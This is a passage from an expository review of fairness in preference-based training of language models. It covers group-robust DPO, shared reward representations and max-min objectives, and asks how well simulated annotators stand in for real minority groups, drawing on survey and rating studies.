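Ramesh and colleagues first tested GR-DPO on a small numerical problem with two groups and eight possible actions. It had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. It also did better than reweighting, which gives each pair a weight inversely proportional to its group's size. The advantage over reweighting was small when the groups differed only in size, and larger when one group's choices were also harder to learn.

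The main version of this test contains no disagreement about which action is best. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ describe the situation, and let $a = 1 + y/8$ for action $y$. Working through the paper's formulas gives both groups the same reward:

$$a\,(\cos \pi x_1 + \cos \pi x_2) + \frac{3}{a}\,(\sin \pi x_1 + \sin \pi x_2).$$

The groups want the same thing and differ only in the order in which the policy receives the numbers describing each action. The policy can't fit both groups because it must use one list of weights for both orders. This is a real problem in machine learning, but a minority with unusual tastes faces a different one.

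Another version of the experiment, in the appendix, does give the groups different rewards for the same actions. When one group's choices were harder to learn, GR-DPO still had the lowest worst-group reward error. GR-IPO, a variant with a squared loss, did worse on that measure than the same method without group weights. The paper attributes this to overfitting.

For the language-model test, Ramesh and colleagues used GR-IPO to train Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on *GlobalOpinionQA* survey questions from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. Compared with the version without group weights, GR-IPO lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. It did this by giving more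 weight to two countries on which the model had done badly before preference training.

Each prompt named the country, so the policy could give Japan and Nigeria different answers to the same question. GR-IPO therefore had to learn some countries' answers better but did not have to choose between countries. The labels also leave out disagreement within a country. If 55% of Egyptians chose one answer and 45% another, the training data contain only the first as a preferred answer. The test sets were also small. Egypt's had 57 questions, a tenth of its total, so its accuracy has a standard error of up to 6.6 percentage points in each run.

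### When the worst-off group is scarce

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, max–min training brings the groups close to parity only at a minority share of about 20%. Below that share, training still optimizes for the worst-off group, but the minority's reward model is too inaccurate to guide it.

The proposed remedy is to let the groups share part of their reward model. GPT-2, whose own parameters stay fixed, turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. With separate reward models, each group learns its own $d$ weights on these numbers. *SharedRep-RLHF* adds a shared layer $B$, which combines them into $K$ traits, and gives each group a short list of weights $w_u$ on the traits:

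$$r_u(x,y) = \big\langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u \big\rangle.$$

Everyone's pairs help to train $B$, so the model has to learn only the $K$ numbers in $w_u$ from a small group's pairs alone. For example, if both groups like short reviews, the model can learn to recognize brevity from the majority's data, and then it needs the minority's data only to estimate how much that group values brevity.

The shared layer has better film-review results at every minority share. If both groups' scores use the same measure of conciseness, subtracting the 30% conciseness component from the minority's score shows the average sentiment.

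| Minority share | Minority score, separate → shared | Conciseness (majority score), separate → shared | Implied sentiment, separate → shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 → 0.687 | 0.445 → 0.693 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.628 → 0.690 | 0.567 → 0.670 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.647 → 0.706 | 0.592 → 0.767 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.673 → 0.725 | 0.523 → 0.750 | 0.74 → 0.71 |

At a 1% share, the minority gained 0.097 points, about three quarters of which came from shorter reviews. At 20%, the reviews became slightly less positive, and brevity accounts for the whole gain. This is to be expected because the majority's labels contain no preference about sentiment, so the shared layer can't learn to recognize it from them. The shared layer therefore helped the minority mainly on brevity, which both groups prefer, and much less on sentiment.

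In the mathematics task, where the shared preference for correct answers makes up only 20% of each group's score, the results are mixed:

| Minority share | Minority score, separate models | Minority score, shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer does better up to a 10% minority share and worse above it. Its minority score falls from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share of the data rises twentyfold. If the method were learning the minority's preference from its labels, more labels should have raised the score. Some of the decline may be due to variation between training runs.

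In the dialogue task, when the small group had a 1% share, the shared layer raised that group's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the large group's from −0.119 to −0.329. The large group was already worse off, so the shared layer made the outcome worse by the max–min standard.

### Why the shared layer might help

With two groups, a shared layer with two or more traits doesn't restrict the reward models, because one trait can be the first group's complete reward and another can be the second group's. The best fit to the data is then what two separate models would learn. All three tasks have two groups, and *SharedRep-RLHF* uses $K = 2$ for film reviews and dialogue and $K = 16$ for mathematics. Any gain from the shared layer must therefore come from how training proceeds.

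One possible explanation is that the separate minority model received too little training. If there is one pair for each training review, a 1% minority's own model gets only five updates, while a model trained on everyone's pairs gets 245. Giving the separate models 245 updates as well would test this explanation with little extra compute. The researchers also chose $K$ by comparing the results of several values, but they didn't tune the separate models this way.

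*SharedRep-RLHF* also offers a theoretical explanation. Its Lemma 3.3 bounds the error in every group's reward by a quantity proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ counts the pairs from all groups, not just the group's own $N_u$ pairs.

The bound can't hold for every group. If a group supplies no pairs, its weights $w_u$ don't appear in the training loss, so a model in which the group cares only about brevity fits the data exactly as well as one in which it cares only about positive reviews. More pairs from the majority would not help to choose between these models, yet the bound implies that the group's error approaches zero.

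The mistake comes near the end of the proof. The argument starts with a sum in which each group's error is counted only on its own pairs. It then replaces this sum with one group's error on all groups' pairs, which can be much larger. Without that replacement, the same steps give a bound that depends on $N_u$ again. Sharing could still reduce the error when there are many groups and few traits, because each group would have fewer numbers to learn. But a valid bound would need a term for the group's own data.

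Another theorem, that the shared model has an advantage over separate models, assumes that every reward function the model can represent gives clearly different scores to all the responses to at least one prompt. But one of these functions scores every response zero, so the assumption never holds.

### What "lowest" means

The most serious objection to max–min training is that preference data can't establish which group is worst off. Predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores, so adding 3 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group has the lowest average.

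Suppose a policy must always give one of three kinds of film review, and the two groups score them as follows. The last two columns represent the same preferences as the brevity group's original scores.

| Review | Sentiment group | Brevity group | Brevity group, plus 3 | Brevity group, minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and glowing | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Medium and positive | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
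| Short and neutral | 0 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| **Max–min choice** | | Medium | Long | Short |

Any of the three reviews can win, depending on a constant that comparisons cannot determine. The average of the two groups' scores always favours the medium review, because adding a constant changes all three averages by the same amount.

Shirali and colleagues generalize this in their Proposition 3.1, which covers any rule that combines the groups' scores for a response into one number. If the rule must rank responses the same way for every set of scores consistent with the preference data, then, under mild conditions, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the groups' scores plus a constant. This excludes the max–min objective. They recommend the plain average across people and argue that unequal weights would need a strong justification. Max–min training also ends up maximizing a weighted sum,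 as shown above, but its weights depend partly on the arbitrary constants.

An egalitarian can answer that the proposition assumes too much by limiting a rule to information from comparisons, which does not include how well off anyone is. Someone who cares about the worst-off should therefore collect other evidence, such as ratings of whether an answer is acceptable, instead of giving up the goal. Using the average also requires an assumption, since a one-point difference in Bradley–Terry scores must matter equally to every group. In a simulation, the experimenter defines the gold scores and can decide that 0.4 for one group is worse than 0.5 for another. The objection then applies to the learned reward models, which lose that information.

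One practical fix is to measure each group's gain over the starting model. This removes the arbitrary constant but favours the status quo. If the starting model writes long, glowing reviews, switching to medium ones gives the brevity group a gain of 1 point and the sentiment group a gain of −0.5. A max–min rule keeps the long reviews because switching would lower the smallest gain from 0 to −0.5.

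The conference version of *SharedRep-RLHF* acknowledges that preference comparisons don't determine the constant added to each group's rewards, but argues that its linear reward model makes the groups comparable anyway. The linear form does remove the free constant, but the zero point then depends on how GPT-2 represents text. Adding the same vector to every $\phi(x,y)$ would shift each group's scores by a different amount without changing any predicted preference, and there is no reason to think that the original zero point measures anyone's welfare.

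The same problem also undermines the paper's lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over responses. Suppose one group scores two responses at 1 and 2, and another scores them at −2 and −4. The second group is worse off under every policy. But with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model equally likely to write either response, its ideal policy is more concentrated than the first group's, at 88% to 12% compared with 73% to 27%. The linear reward model allows this example, so the lemma is false as stated. The paper's estimate of how much data max–min training needs depends on this lemma.

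In the film-review experiments, the learned reward models may have identified the wrong group as worst off. With separate reward models, the majority's gold score was lower than the minority's at every minority share. A loop that used the gold scores would have kept training for the majority, and the policy trained on the gold scores shows that much higher scores were possible for both groups. Researchers could check this explanation by recording, at each step, which group the loop selects and which has the lower gold score.

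### Normalizing rewards by group

Some newer work rescales each group's rewards without trying to identify the worst-off group. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies a reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO's name, "group" means a batch of answers to one prompt. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the batch's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards. Answers with positive results become more likely, and those with negative results become less likely.

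Personalized GRPO uses the history of the user's preference group instead. If $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards seen so far for preference group $p$, an answer with reward $R$ counts as

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

For a hard-to-please group with a mean reward of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer that scores 0.4 counts as +1. For an easy-to-please group with a mean of 0.8, an answer that scores 0.8 counts as 0. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards, or multiplying them by the same positive number, does not change the normalized values once the group's reward history reflects the change.

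This avoids the scaling objection but discards the information that a max–min objective needs, because every group's typical answer counts as 0, however badly off the group is. The policy also receives the user's preference as input, so it can answer each group differently without resolving conflicts between them.

It is less clear that ordinary GRPO has the bias Personalized GRPO is meant to fix. In Wang and colleagues' formula, all the answers in a batch are for the same user and prompt, so a majority user's rewards never enter a minority user's batch. Personalized GRPO may instead help by changing how much each batch counts. When all the answers in a batch score almost the same, ordinary GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, which magnifies trivial differences. Personalized GRPO uses the group's longer history, which gives a steadier scale.

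Personalized GRPO was slightly better than ordinary GRPO at predicting which of four films a user watched next, with 65.77% accuracy compared with 63.79%. The researchers clustered users by profile, and training with ten clusters gave higher rewards than training with one. Overall accuracy could rise even if only the largest clusters benefited, so testing whether the method helps minorities would require each cluster's accuracy and size.

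## How closely simulated annotators match people

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues hired crowdworkers to choose between pairs of responses and had language models judge the same kind of pairs. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 was about as good as a person. Crowdworkers and a pool of simulated annotators also both tended to prefer longer responses (62% of the time for crowdworkers and 64% for the pool) and responses that contained lists (69% and 63%).

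Out of 34 applicants, the researchers kept the 16 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own answers on more than 70% of test questions, so the group was not a cross-section of the public. They later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which raised the measured agreement between people and GPT-4.

A simulator can also score higher on agreement with a majority by being less varied than people. If each crowdworker picks the more popular response 74% of the time, one worker will agree with the majority of three others on 66% of pairs, as in this study. A simulator that always picked the more popular response, which no person does, would agree with that majority on 83%.

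Dubois and colleagues therefore also measured variability, meaning how often a new label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source. It was about 35% for crowdworkers and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. This difference affected training. With the crowdworkers' labels, optimizing harder against the reward model first raised the policy's win rate and then lowered it, much as Gao and colleagues had found with gold reward models. With the GPT-4 labels, the win rate kept rising. A researcher relying on those labels would have trained for too long and wrongly concluded that picking the best of 1,024 responses works much better than PPO.

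Using 13 different prompts fixed this only when the researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They tried several flipping rates and kept the lowest one that produced the human pattern, so the match partly results from tuning. The flips also raised the simulated pool's variability to 43%, which is higher than that of people.

### Three kinds of error

A single agreement figure combines different kinds of error, which affect experiments on minorities differently. A simulator can get a group's average wrong, give its members too little variety, or get the relation between their answers wrong. In the invented example below, five people and five simulated annotators from one group each judge ten pairs of responses that differ in length and ten that differ in friendliness. The table shows how often each chose the shorter or the friendlier response.

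| Member | Person: shorter | Person: friendlier | Simulated: shorter | Simulated: friendlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Average** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Standard deviation** | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The simulated members' average preferences match the people's exactly, but vary only a fifth as much from member to member. The people who like short responses dislike friendly ones, while the simulated members who like short responses also like friendly ones. A fairly short, fairly friendly style suits one person in five, and the rest form two groups with opposite preferences. An experimenter with only the simulated labels would conclude that this style suits the whole group.

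Training aims for the wrong target if a simulated group's average preference is wrong. Too little variety within the group makes it easier to detect than it would be in real data, and hides any minority within it. Wrong relations between preferences cause errors in methods that infer one preference from another, such as the user vectors of Poddar and colleagues.

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from surveys. Researchers have a language model answer as people with given characteristics, then compare this "silicon sample" with real respondents. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated answers with those in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations. The models matched the spread of answers much less well. Their standard deviation averaged only about 24% of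 the human one and was too small on every question. It came closest on homosexuality, which the paper describes as Singapore's one live moral dispute, reaching up to 70% of the human figure. The models may vary their answers mainly where a public disagreement is well known.

Simulations of particular people also vary less than the people they copy. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of "digital twins" in which this was true on 154 of 164 measures. The correlation between individual twins and their human counterparts was only about 0.2.

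Too little variety within simulated groups can make the groups look more different than they are. If two groups' averages differ by 0.1 standard deviations and the spread within each group shrinks to 24% of its original size, the same difference becomes 0.42 standard deviations. An experimenter could then find a conflict between groups that barely disagree. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* also cites a finding that 68–83% of effects absent in human data became statistically significant in synthetic data.

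*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several cases in which simulated people's answers to different questions weren't correlated the way real people's are. Neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, and simulated philosophers' views were too strongly correlated across questions. Language models can predict fairly well which attitudes go together in a population, but they don't reliably reproduce those patterns in the people they simulate. If every simulated member of a minority holds all the opinions typical of that minority, sorting annotators into groups becomes unrealistically easy.

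Comparing averages misses both of these problems, yet *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) notes that researchers often evaluate silicon samples by their overall agreement with survey data.

### Whether simulation is worse for minorities

*SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, and the best model scored about 41 out of 100. Scores rose with model size, so newer models may do better. Models had more trouble simulating specific demographic groups. The benchmark also found a trade-off between standard alignment training and simulating diverse opinions, which is a problem for preference experiments because the simulated annotators are usually chat models that have had that training.

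Not every demographic group is a minority. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews more specific evidence that simulated responses may be less accurate and less varied for historically disadvantaged groups, older people and others who are poorly represented online.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured the gap for several groups in one survey. In May 2020, 1,466 South Koreans had rated the accuracy of 36 COVID-19 claims, half of them false. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on the answers of 74 respondents and used it to predict those of the other 1,392. They scored each person on discernment, the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones. They then correlated discernment with up to 12 characteristics, such as age and faith in intuition, once for the real answers and once for the simulated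 ones. The third column below shows how well the two sets of correlations matched, with 1 as a perfect match and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Respondents | Number | Match between the two sets of correlations | Correlation between real and simulated discernment | Average error in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,392 | 0.85 (0.76–0.89) | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 (0.00–0.65) | 0.17 | 0.61 |
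| Independents | 812 | 0.86 (0.74–0.91) | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 (0.46–0.85) | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Aged 55–69 | 434 | 0.69 (0.51–0.80) | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The figure of 0.40 mainly reflects an error in the relation between answers, because the simulator did not capture which kinds of conservative are good at telling true claims from false ones. Its average error for a conservative was the same as for everybody else. The figure is not the share of conservatives' answers that the simulator got right.

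The small number of conservatives probably explains part of the fall. A correlation has a standard error of about 0.07 with 215 people and 0.03 with 1,392, so even a simulator with the right relationships would match the conservatives' figures less closely. Drawing random samples of 215 from all the respondents would show how much the match falls because of sample size alone. Conservatives were also scarce in the training data, making up only about 11 of the 74 respondents if those 74 had the same political mix as the rest. The intervals don't include variation from the choice of those 74 or from the training run, and Choi and colleagues call the gaps suggestive.

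A simulator can also lose minority opinions through the way it reports answers. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, compared two ways to combine the answers of personas from one demographic group. In the first, each persona picks one answer and the researchers count the picks. In the second, each persona gives a percentage for every answer and the researchers average them. Across 964 survey questions, the single picks concentrated on one answer and often left others with none. The averaged percentages were closer to the real results.

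An answer can get no votes even when the model's probabilities reflect divided opinion. If the model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40% for each of 30 personas, and always picks the likelier answer, B gets no votes. Some answers with no votes are normal in small samples, since 30 real people would miss an opinion held by 5% of their group about a fifth of the time. But using up to 100 personas made little difference. An experimenter who asks a prompted annotator for one choice per preference pair runs the same risk of making a divided group look unanimous.

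### Outsiders' views and flattened groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) suggests that a model told to speak as a member of a group may imitate what outsiders think instead of what members think. This is because online text rarely identifies its author's demographics, and text that names a group often comes from people outside it.

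To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers the responses of four language models from 2023 resembled more. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' responses were often closer to the outsiders' imitations, both on life in America and on politics. For example, GPT-4's response about immigration as a person with impaired vision focused on not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

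This happened to White people as well as to minorities. On life in America, the White persona was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, more than for any other identity the researchers single out. On politics, it was closer in only 15 of 48.

Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal in the tasks most relevant to simulated annotators. When the models judged whether a message was toxic or restated a text more positively, identity made little difference to the answers. The models still gave less varied answers than people on every question. In 100 responses, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible categories. Part of that gap could come from the grading, since people categorized their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorized the models'. But direct measures of the text also showed less variety. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output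 more random, produced nonsense before it matched the range of meanings in people's answers.

Somewhat newer models also exaggerate group differences. Penn State describes a comparison of more than 1,500 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with people of similar backgrounds. The personas used more of the stereotyped language that people often apply to minorities.

### How much demographics predict

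Simulating a minority from its demographics makes sense only if demographics help predict its members' judgments. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,648 ratings from 2,614 annotators who judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

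For new texts rated by annotators the model had already seen, demographics improved the predictions a little and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID did not improve them further. For annotators the model had not seen, demographics were almost useless.

The small gain from demographics came mostly from annotators whose combination of traits nobody else shared. In the offensiveness data, only one annotator was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his description identified him. The gain was almost zero for annotators with common combinations. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that people with rare backgrounds may instead have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly. Their data can't rule this out, because there is no second person with the same profile to test a model on.

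The weak link between demographics and ratings may be a bigger problem than the language models themselves. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that annotators' characteristics explain less than 10% of the variation in several datasets. Even if membership in one of two equally large groups explained 10% and ratings were normally distributed, a random rating from the higher-rating group would exceed one from the other group only about 68% of the time. A simulated group whose members always agree is therefore a poor model of real annotators. Demographics can matter more for particular content, such as when annotators of different races judge texts about race.

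An experimenter who wants to imitate real people should start from those people's past judgments where possible. Even then, individual ratings are hard to predict, and Orlikowski and colleagues describe their best models' scores as moderate.

### What simulators do well

Simulated annotators can be useful for screening methods even when they are inaccurate about individuals. Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 systems with both simulated annotators and crowdworkers, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. For only the systems they had trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94. Having people evaluate one system cost $242, while simulated annotators would cost about $10. A researcher could screen 20 methods this way and pay people to judge only the best few.

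The size of the differences was less reliable. PPO won 47% of comparisons in simulation and 55% with people, and ChatGPT beat PPO in simulation but not with people. The ranking also concerned overall quality. A method that ranks first for a typical crowdworker may rank last for a minority, which this comparison does not test.

The most realistic simulator produced worse training data than a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator. When people judged the results, a policy trained on the realistic simulator's noisy labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% of its starting model. A policy trained on the single GPT-4 annotator's labels won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%.

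Fitting a simulator to human data can make it more accurate, depending on the method. In Choi and colleagues' survey, the best fine-tuned model had a distance of 0.17 from the real distribution of discernment, compared with 0.48 for the better of two prompts without examples. But another model fine-tuned on data from the same 74 people, which wrote its answers as text instead of using a separate classification layer, had a distance of 0.63.

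Lee and colleagues built personas from real respondents' demographics and their answers to 80% of the questions in a US survey, and used them to predict how demographic groups answered the rest. The average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.134, compared with 0.149 when the prompt gave only one characteristic, such as sex. The personas' advantage was largest for small groups. Without the demographic information, the personas did worse than the single-characteristic prompt, at 0.163. Personas based on shopping histories or film reviews rarely helped.

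### Groups that represent nobody

These tests don't apply to a group simulated by a length rule, because the rule isn't meant to match real people's choices. The experimenter only has to check that the program applies the rule correctly.

An experimenter who describes a simulated group as a kind of person is making a claim about real people. Calling the brevity group "busy readers" implies that busy readers choose the shorter review, and only busy readers' choices can test that. Jang and colleagues also made a claim about people when they gave GPT-4 an elementary-school preference, because children may or may not be able to follow the answers it selects.

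## Testing the same claims on real people's judgments

Researchers have checked some of the findings from simulated groups against human judgments, though rarely in the same form.

| Finding with simulated groups | Closest test with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward fails users whose preferences conflict | Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal rewards to PRISM and Community Alignment | Almost no gain over a shared reward |
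| Different groups' labels produce different models | Ali and colleagues trained one model per demographic group | Small but consistent differences |
| Majority votes discard useful dissent | Ali and colleagues trained on all ratings and on majority votes | All ratings reduced toxicity more |
| Training for the worst-off group helps it | Ramesh and colleagues used survey answers from five countries | Lower loss for the worst-off country |

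None of these studies varies a real group's share of the data while holding everything else fixed, as the film-review experiments do, so the claim that a group loses more as its share shrinks still rests mostly on simulation and theory.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct of these tests. Participants in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. An uncensored language model generated the responses, so participants saw a lot of offensive text.

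Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they are probably differences in odds. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response above some point on the toxicity scale, a man's chance would be 45%. On the emotional awareness scale, a 50% chance for a White participant would correspond to a 59% chance for a Black participant.

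A difference in ratings isn't necessarily a conflict, either. If a group rates every response one point higher, its preference pairs stay the same.

For each comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and trained a separate model on each set with DPO. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses and agreed with human experts 85% of the time in a check on 50 responses. The table compares the effect of changing the raters with that of changing the method (0.01 is one percentage point).

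| What differed in training | Quality measured | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or majority votes | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or Group Relative Policy Optimization | Toxicity | 0.139 |

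Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic, and those trained on the ratings of liberals and White participants were more emotionally aware. The paper concludes that technical choices had stronger effects than demographics, but it compares relative changes for the technical choices (53% for keeping all ratings, 22% for the finer scale) with percentage-point differences for demographics. Measured the same way, the rating scale mattered about as much as who did the rating. Even that may overstate the scale's effect, because the two-point version drops all neutral ratings and so leaves less data. Majority voting and the choice of algorithm did matter more than the raters' gender.

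Models trained on ratings from the groups that saw more emotional awareness in the responses scored lower on emotional awareness. This may be because a rater who finds most responses emotionally aware gives the model little information about which ones are better.

The study shows that a group's feedback changes a model, but not that the group prefers the result. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by a single standard, and nobody asked women whether they preferred the model trained on women's ratings. Having members of both groups judge both models would test that. The groups also supplied equal amounts of data, so neither was underrepresented in the data.

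### Disagreement within groups and overlap between them

Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. A model trained on women's ratings therefore averages over women who disagree with one another, much as a pooled model averages over groups. For a group simulated with a fixed scoring rule, alpha would be 1.

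Real people also belong to several groups at once. Of the 1,095 participants, 138 were Black and 208 were conservative or fairly conservative. If politics and ethnicity were unrelated in this sample, about 26 people would be both, and together they would have given about 130 toxicity ratings. That is very little training data. A researcher who wanted to protect this group would also have to decide whether to count its members as part of the Black minority, the conservative minority, or a separate one.

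Overlap also makes the differences between groups harder to interpret. The researchers equalized the number of ratings but don't describe matching the groups on other characteristics. If most of the Black participants lived in the United States, for example, some of the difference between the models trained on Black and White participants' ratings may come from nationality. Simulated groups avoid this problem because their members differ only in the ways the experimenter chose.

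Which real people form a group also depends on the question, whereas a simulated group usually applies one rule to every question. Men and women differed on toxicity and stereotyping, but the regression found no significant difference on emotional awareness. Liberals and conservatives differed on emotional awareness but not significantly on toxicity.

### A minority taste in Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment used the same instruction to ask annotators to start conversations about values with a language model. PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, while Community Alignment had one model write four responses meant to reflect diverse values.

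Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, studied what these datasets can reveal. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to describe the difference between two responses using a few features from a list of 32. A language model then named each feature, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimated how each one affected people's choices.

PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A dataset can't reveal disagreement about something on which its paired responses never differ. Eldagla and colleagues may therefore have found no benefit from personal rewards in PRISM because its responses didn't vary in the ways that divide people. But they also found no benefit in Community Alignment, which makes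 this explanation less convincing.

Movva and colleagues found one preference that divides Community Alignment's annotators. Most prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs, which is close to the 20% minority in Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment.

The 18% aren't a separate group, however. The estimate comes from a model in which each annotator $a$ has a personal preference strength $\beta_a$, drawn from a normal distribution:

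$$\beta_a \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta, \tau^2), \qquad \tau = 0.42.$$

Negative values mean a preference for lists. If 18% of this distribution lies above zero, its mean $\beta$ must be about −0.38. Only about 3% of annotators would then favour paragraphs as strongly as the average annotator favours lists, and half of the 18% would favour paragraphs less than half that strongly. By contrast, every member of the minority in the film-review experiment always picks the shorter review. The paragraph preference is also unusually divisive, since the next most divisive feature had a $\tau$ of only 0.22.

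Adjusting for such mild differences helps only a little. Movva's team learned each annotator's taste for paragraphs from 16 conversations, which raised the AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy on which guessing scores 50%, by 1.1 percentage points. The personalized model of Poddar and colleagues gained 25 points of accuracy with two opposed kinds of simulated user. The measures differ, and Movva's team personalized only one feature, but the contrast fits the weak results of Eldagla and colleagues.

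Preferences also change with the setting. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots' answers, but less likely to win in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A simulated group with the rule "dislikes sustainability" would apply it to questions about climate policy too, and a reward model trained on the human data might make the same mistake.

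### Whether rankings of methods carry over

A researcher choosing a training method mainly needs to know which one is best, so a simulation could get the size of every effect wrong and still be useful. The best test would train the same methods on simulated and human labels, then compare the two rankings. The available evidence is less direct and is mixed. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, simulated and human judges favoured different methods. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal rewards clearly beat a shared reward on planted personas but roughly tied with it on real people.

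Ding and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Their method used true labels for 20% of comparisons and a language model's labels for the rest, and it closed 75–86% of the gap between a policy trained only on the language model's labels and one trained only on true labels. The true labels in this experiment came from a dataset of synthetic personas, although the paper calls them human feedback, so the result shows how to correct one simulator with another, more trusted one.

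The method scores each comparison by how wrong the language model's label is likely to be. Let $\hat p$ be the probability that a small model gives to the persona choosing the first response, and $\hat\mu$ the average probability from three larger models. The expected squared error is

$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^2.$$

If the small model gives 0.9 and the larger ones average 0.4, $s = 0.49$. If all of them give 0.5, $s = 0.25$. The budget for true labels therefore goes first to comparisons on which the small model is confident and the larger ones disagree with it.

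The score is then multiplied by two priorities. The first is a fixed weight for personas the developer has chosen to favour. The second is $(U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$, where $U_i$ is one minus persona $i$'s average squared error so far. With $\rho = 1$, the second priority is the same for every persona. With $\rho = -5$, it is about 26% higher for a persona with $U_i = 0.77$ than for one with $U_i = 0.82$.

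The best rival method closed 50–59% of the gap, and its final utility was 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points lower. The whole gap must have been only about one or two points, so closing most of it is a small gain in utility.

The experiment also shows that helping a chosen group does not necessarily help the worst-off. Doubling the weight of a random 10% of personas and setting $\rho$ to −5 improved the accuracy of the chosen personas' labels by about 4 points, but slightly worsened the labels of the worst-served tenth in three of the four collections. The personas were chosen at random, so they had no minority preference in common.

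In the final evaluation, thirteen people ranked responses from four policies on 96 combinations of persona and prompt, without knowing which method had produced which response. The new method's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.65 for choosing the comparisons on which the small model was least certain and 2.75 for choosing comparisons at random. The methods came in the same order in the simulated evaluation. But the raters judged whether a response suited a described persona, not whether they would want it themselves. Ding and colleagues also tested their selection method on answers to opinion surveys, but didn't train a policy on them.

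### When a filter mistakes dissent for noise

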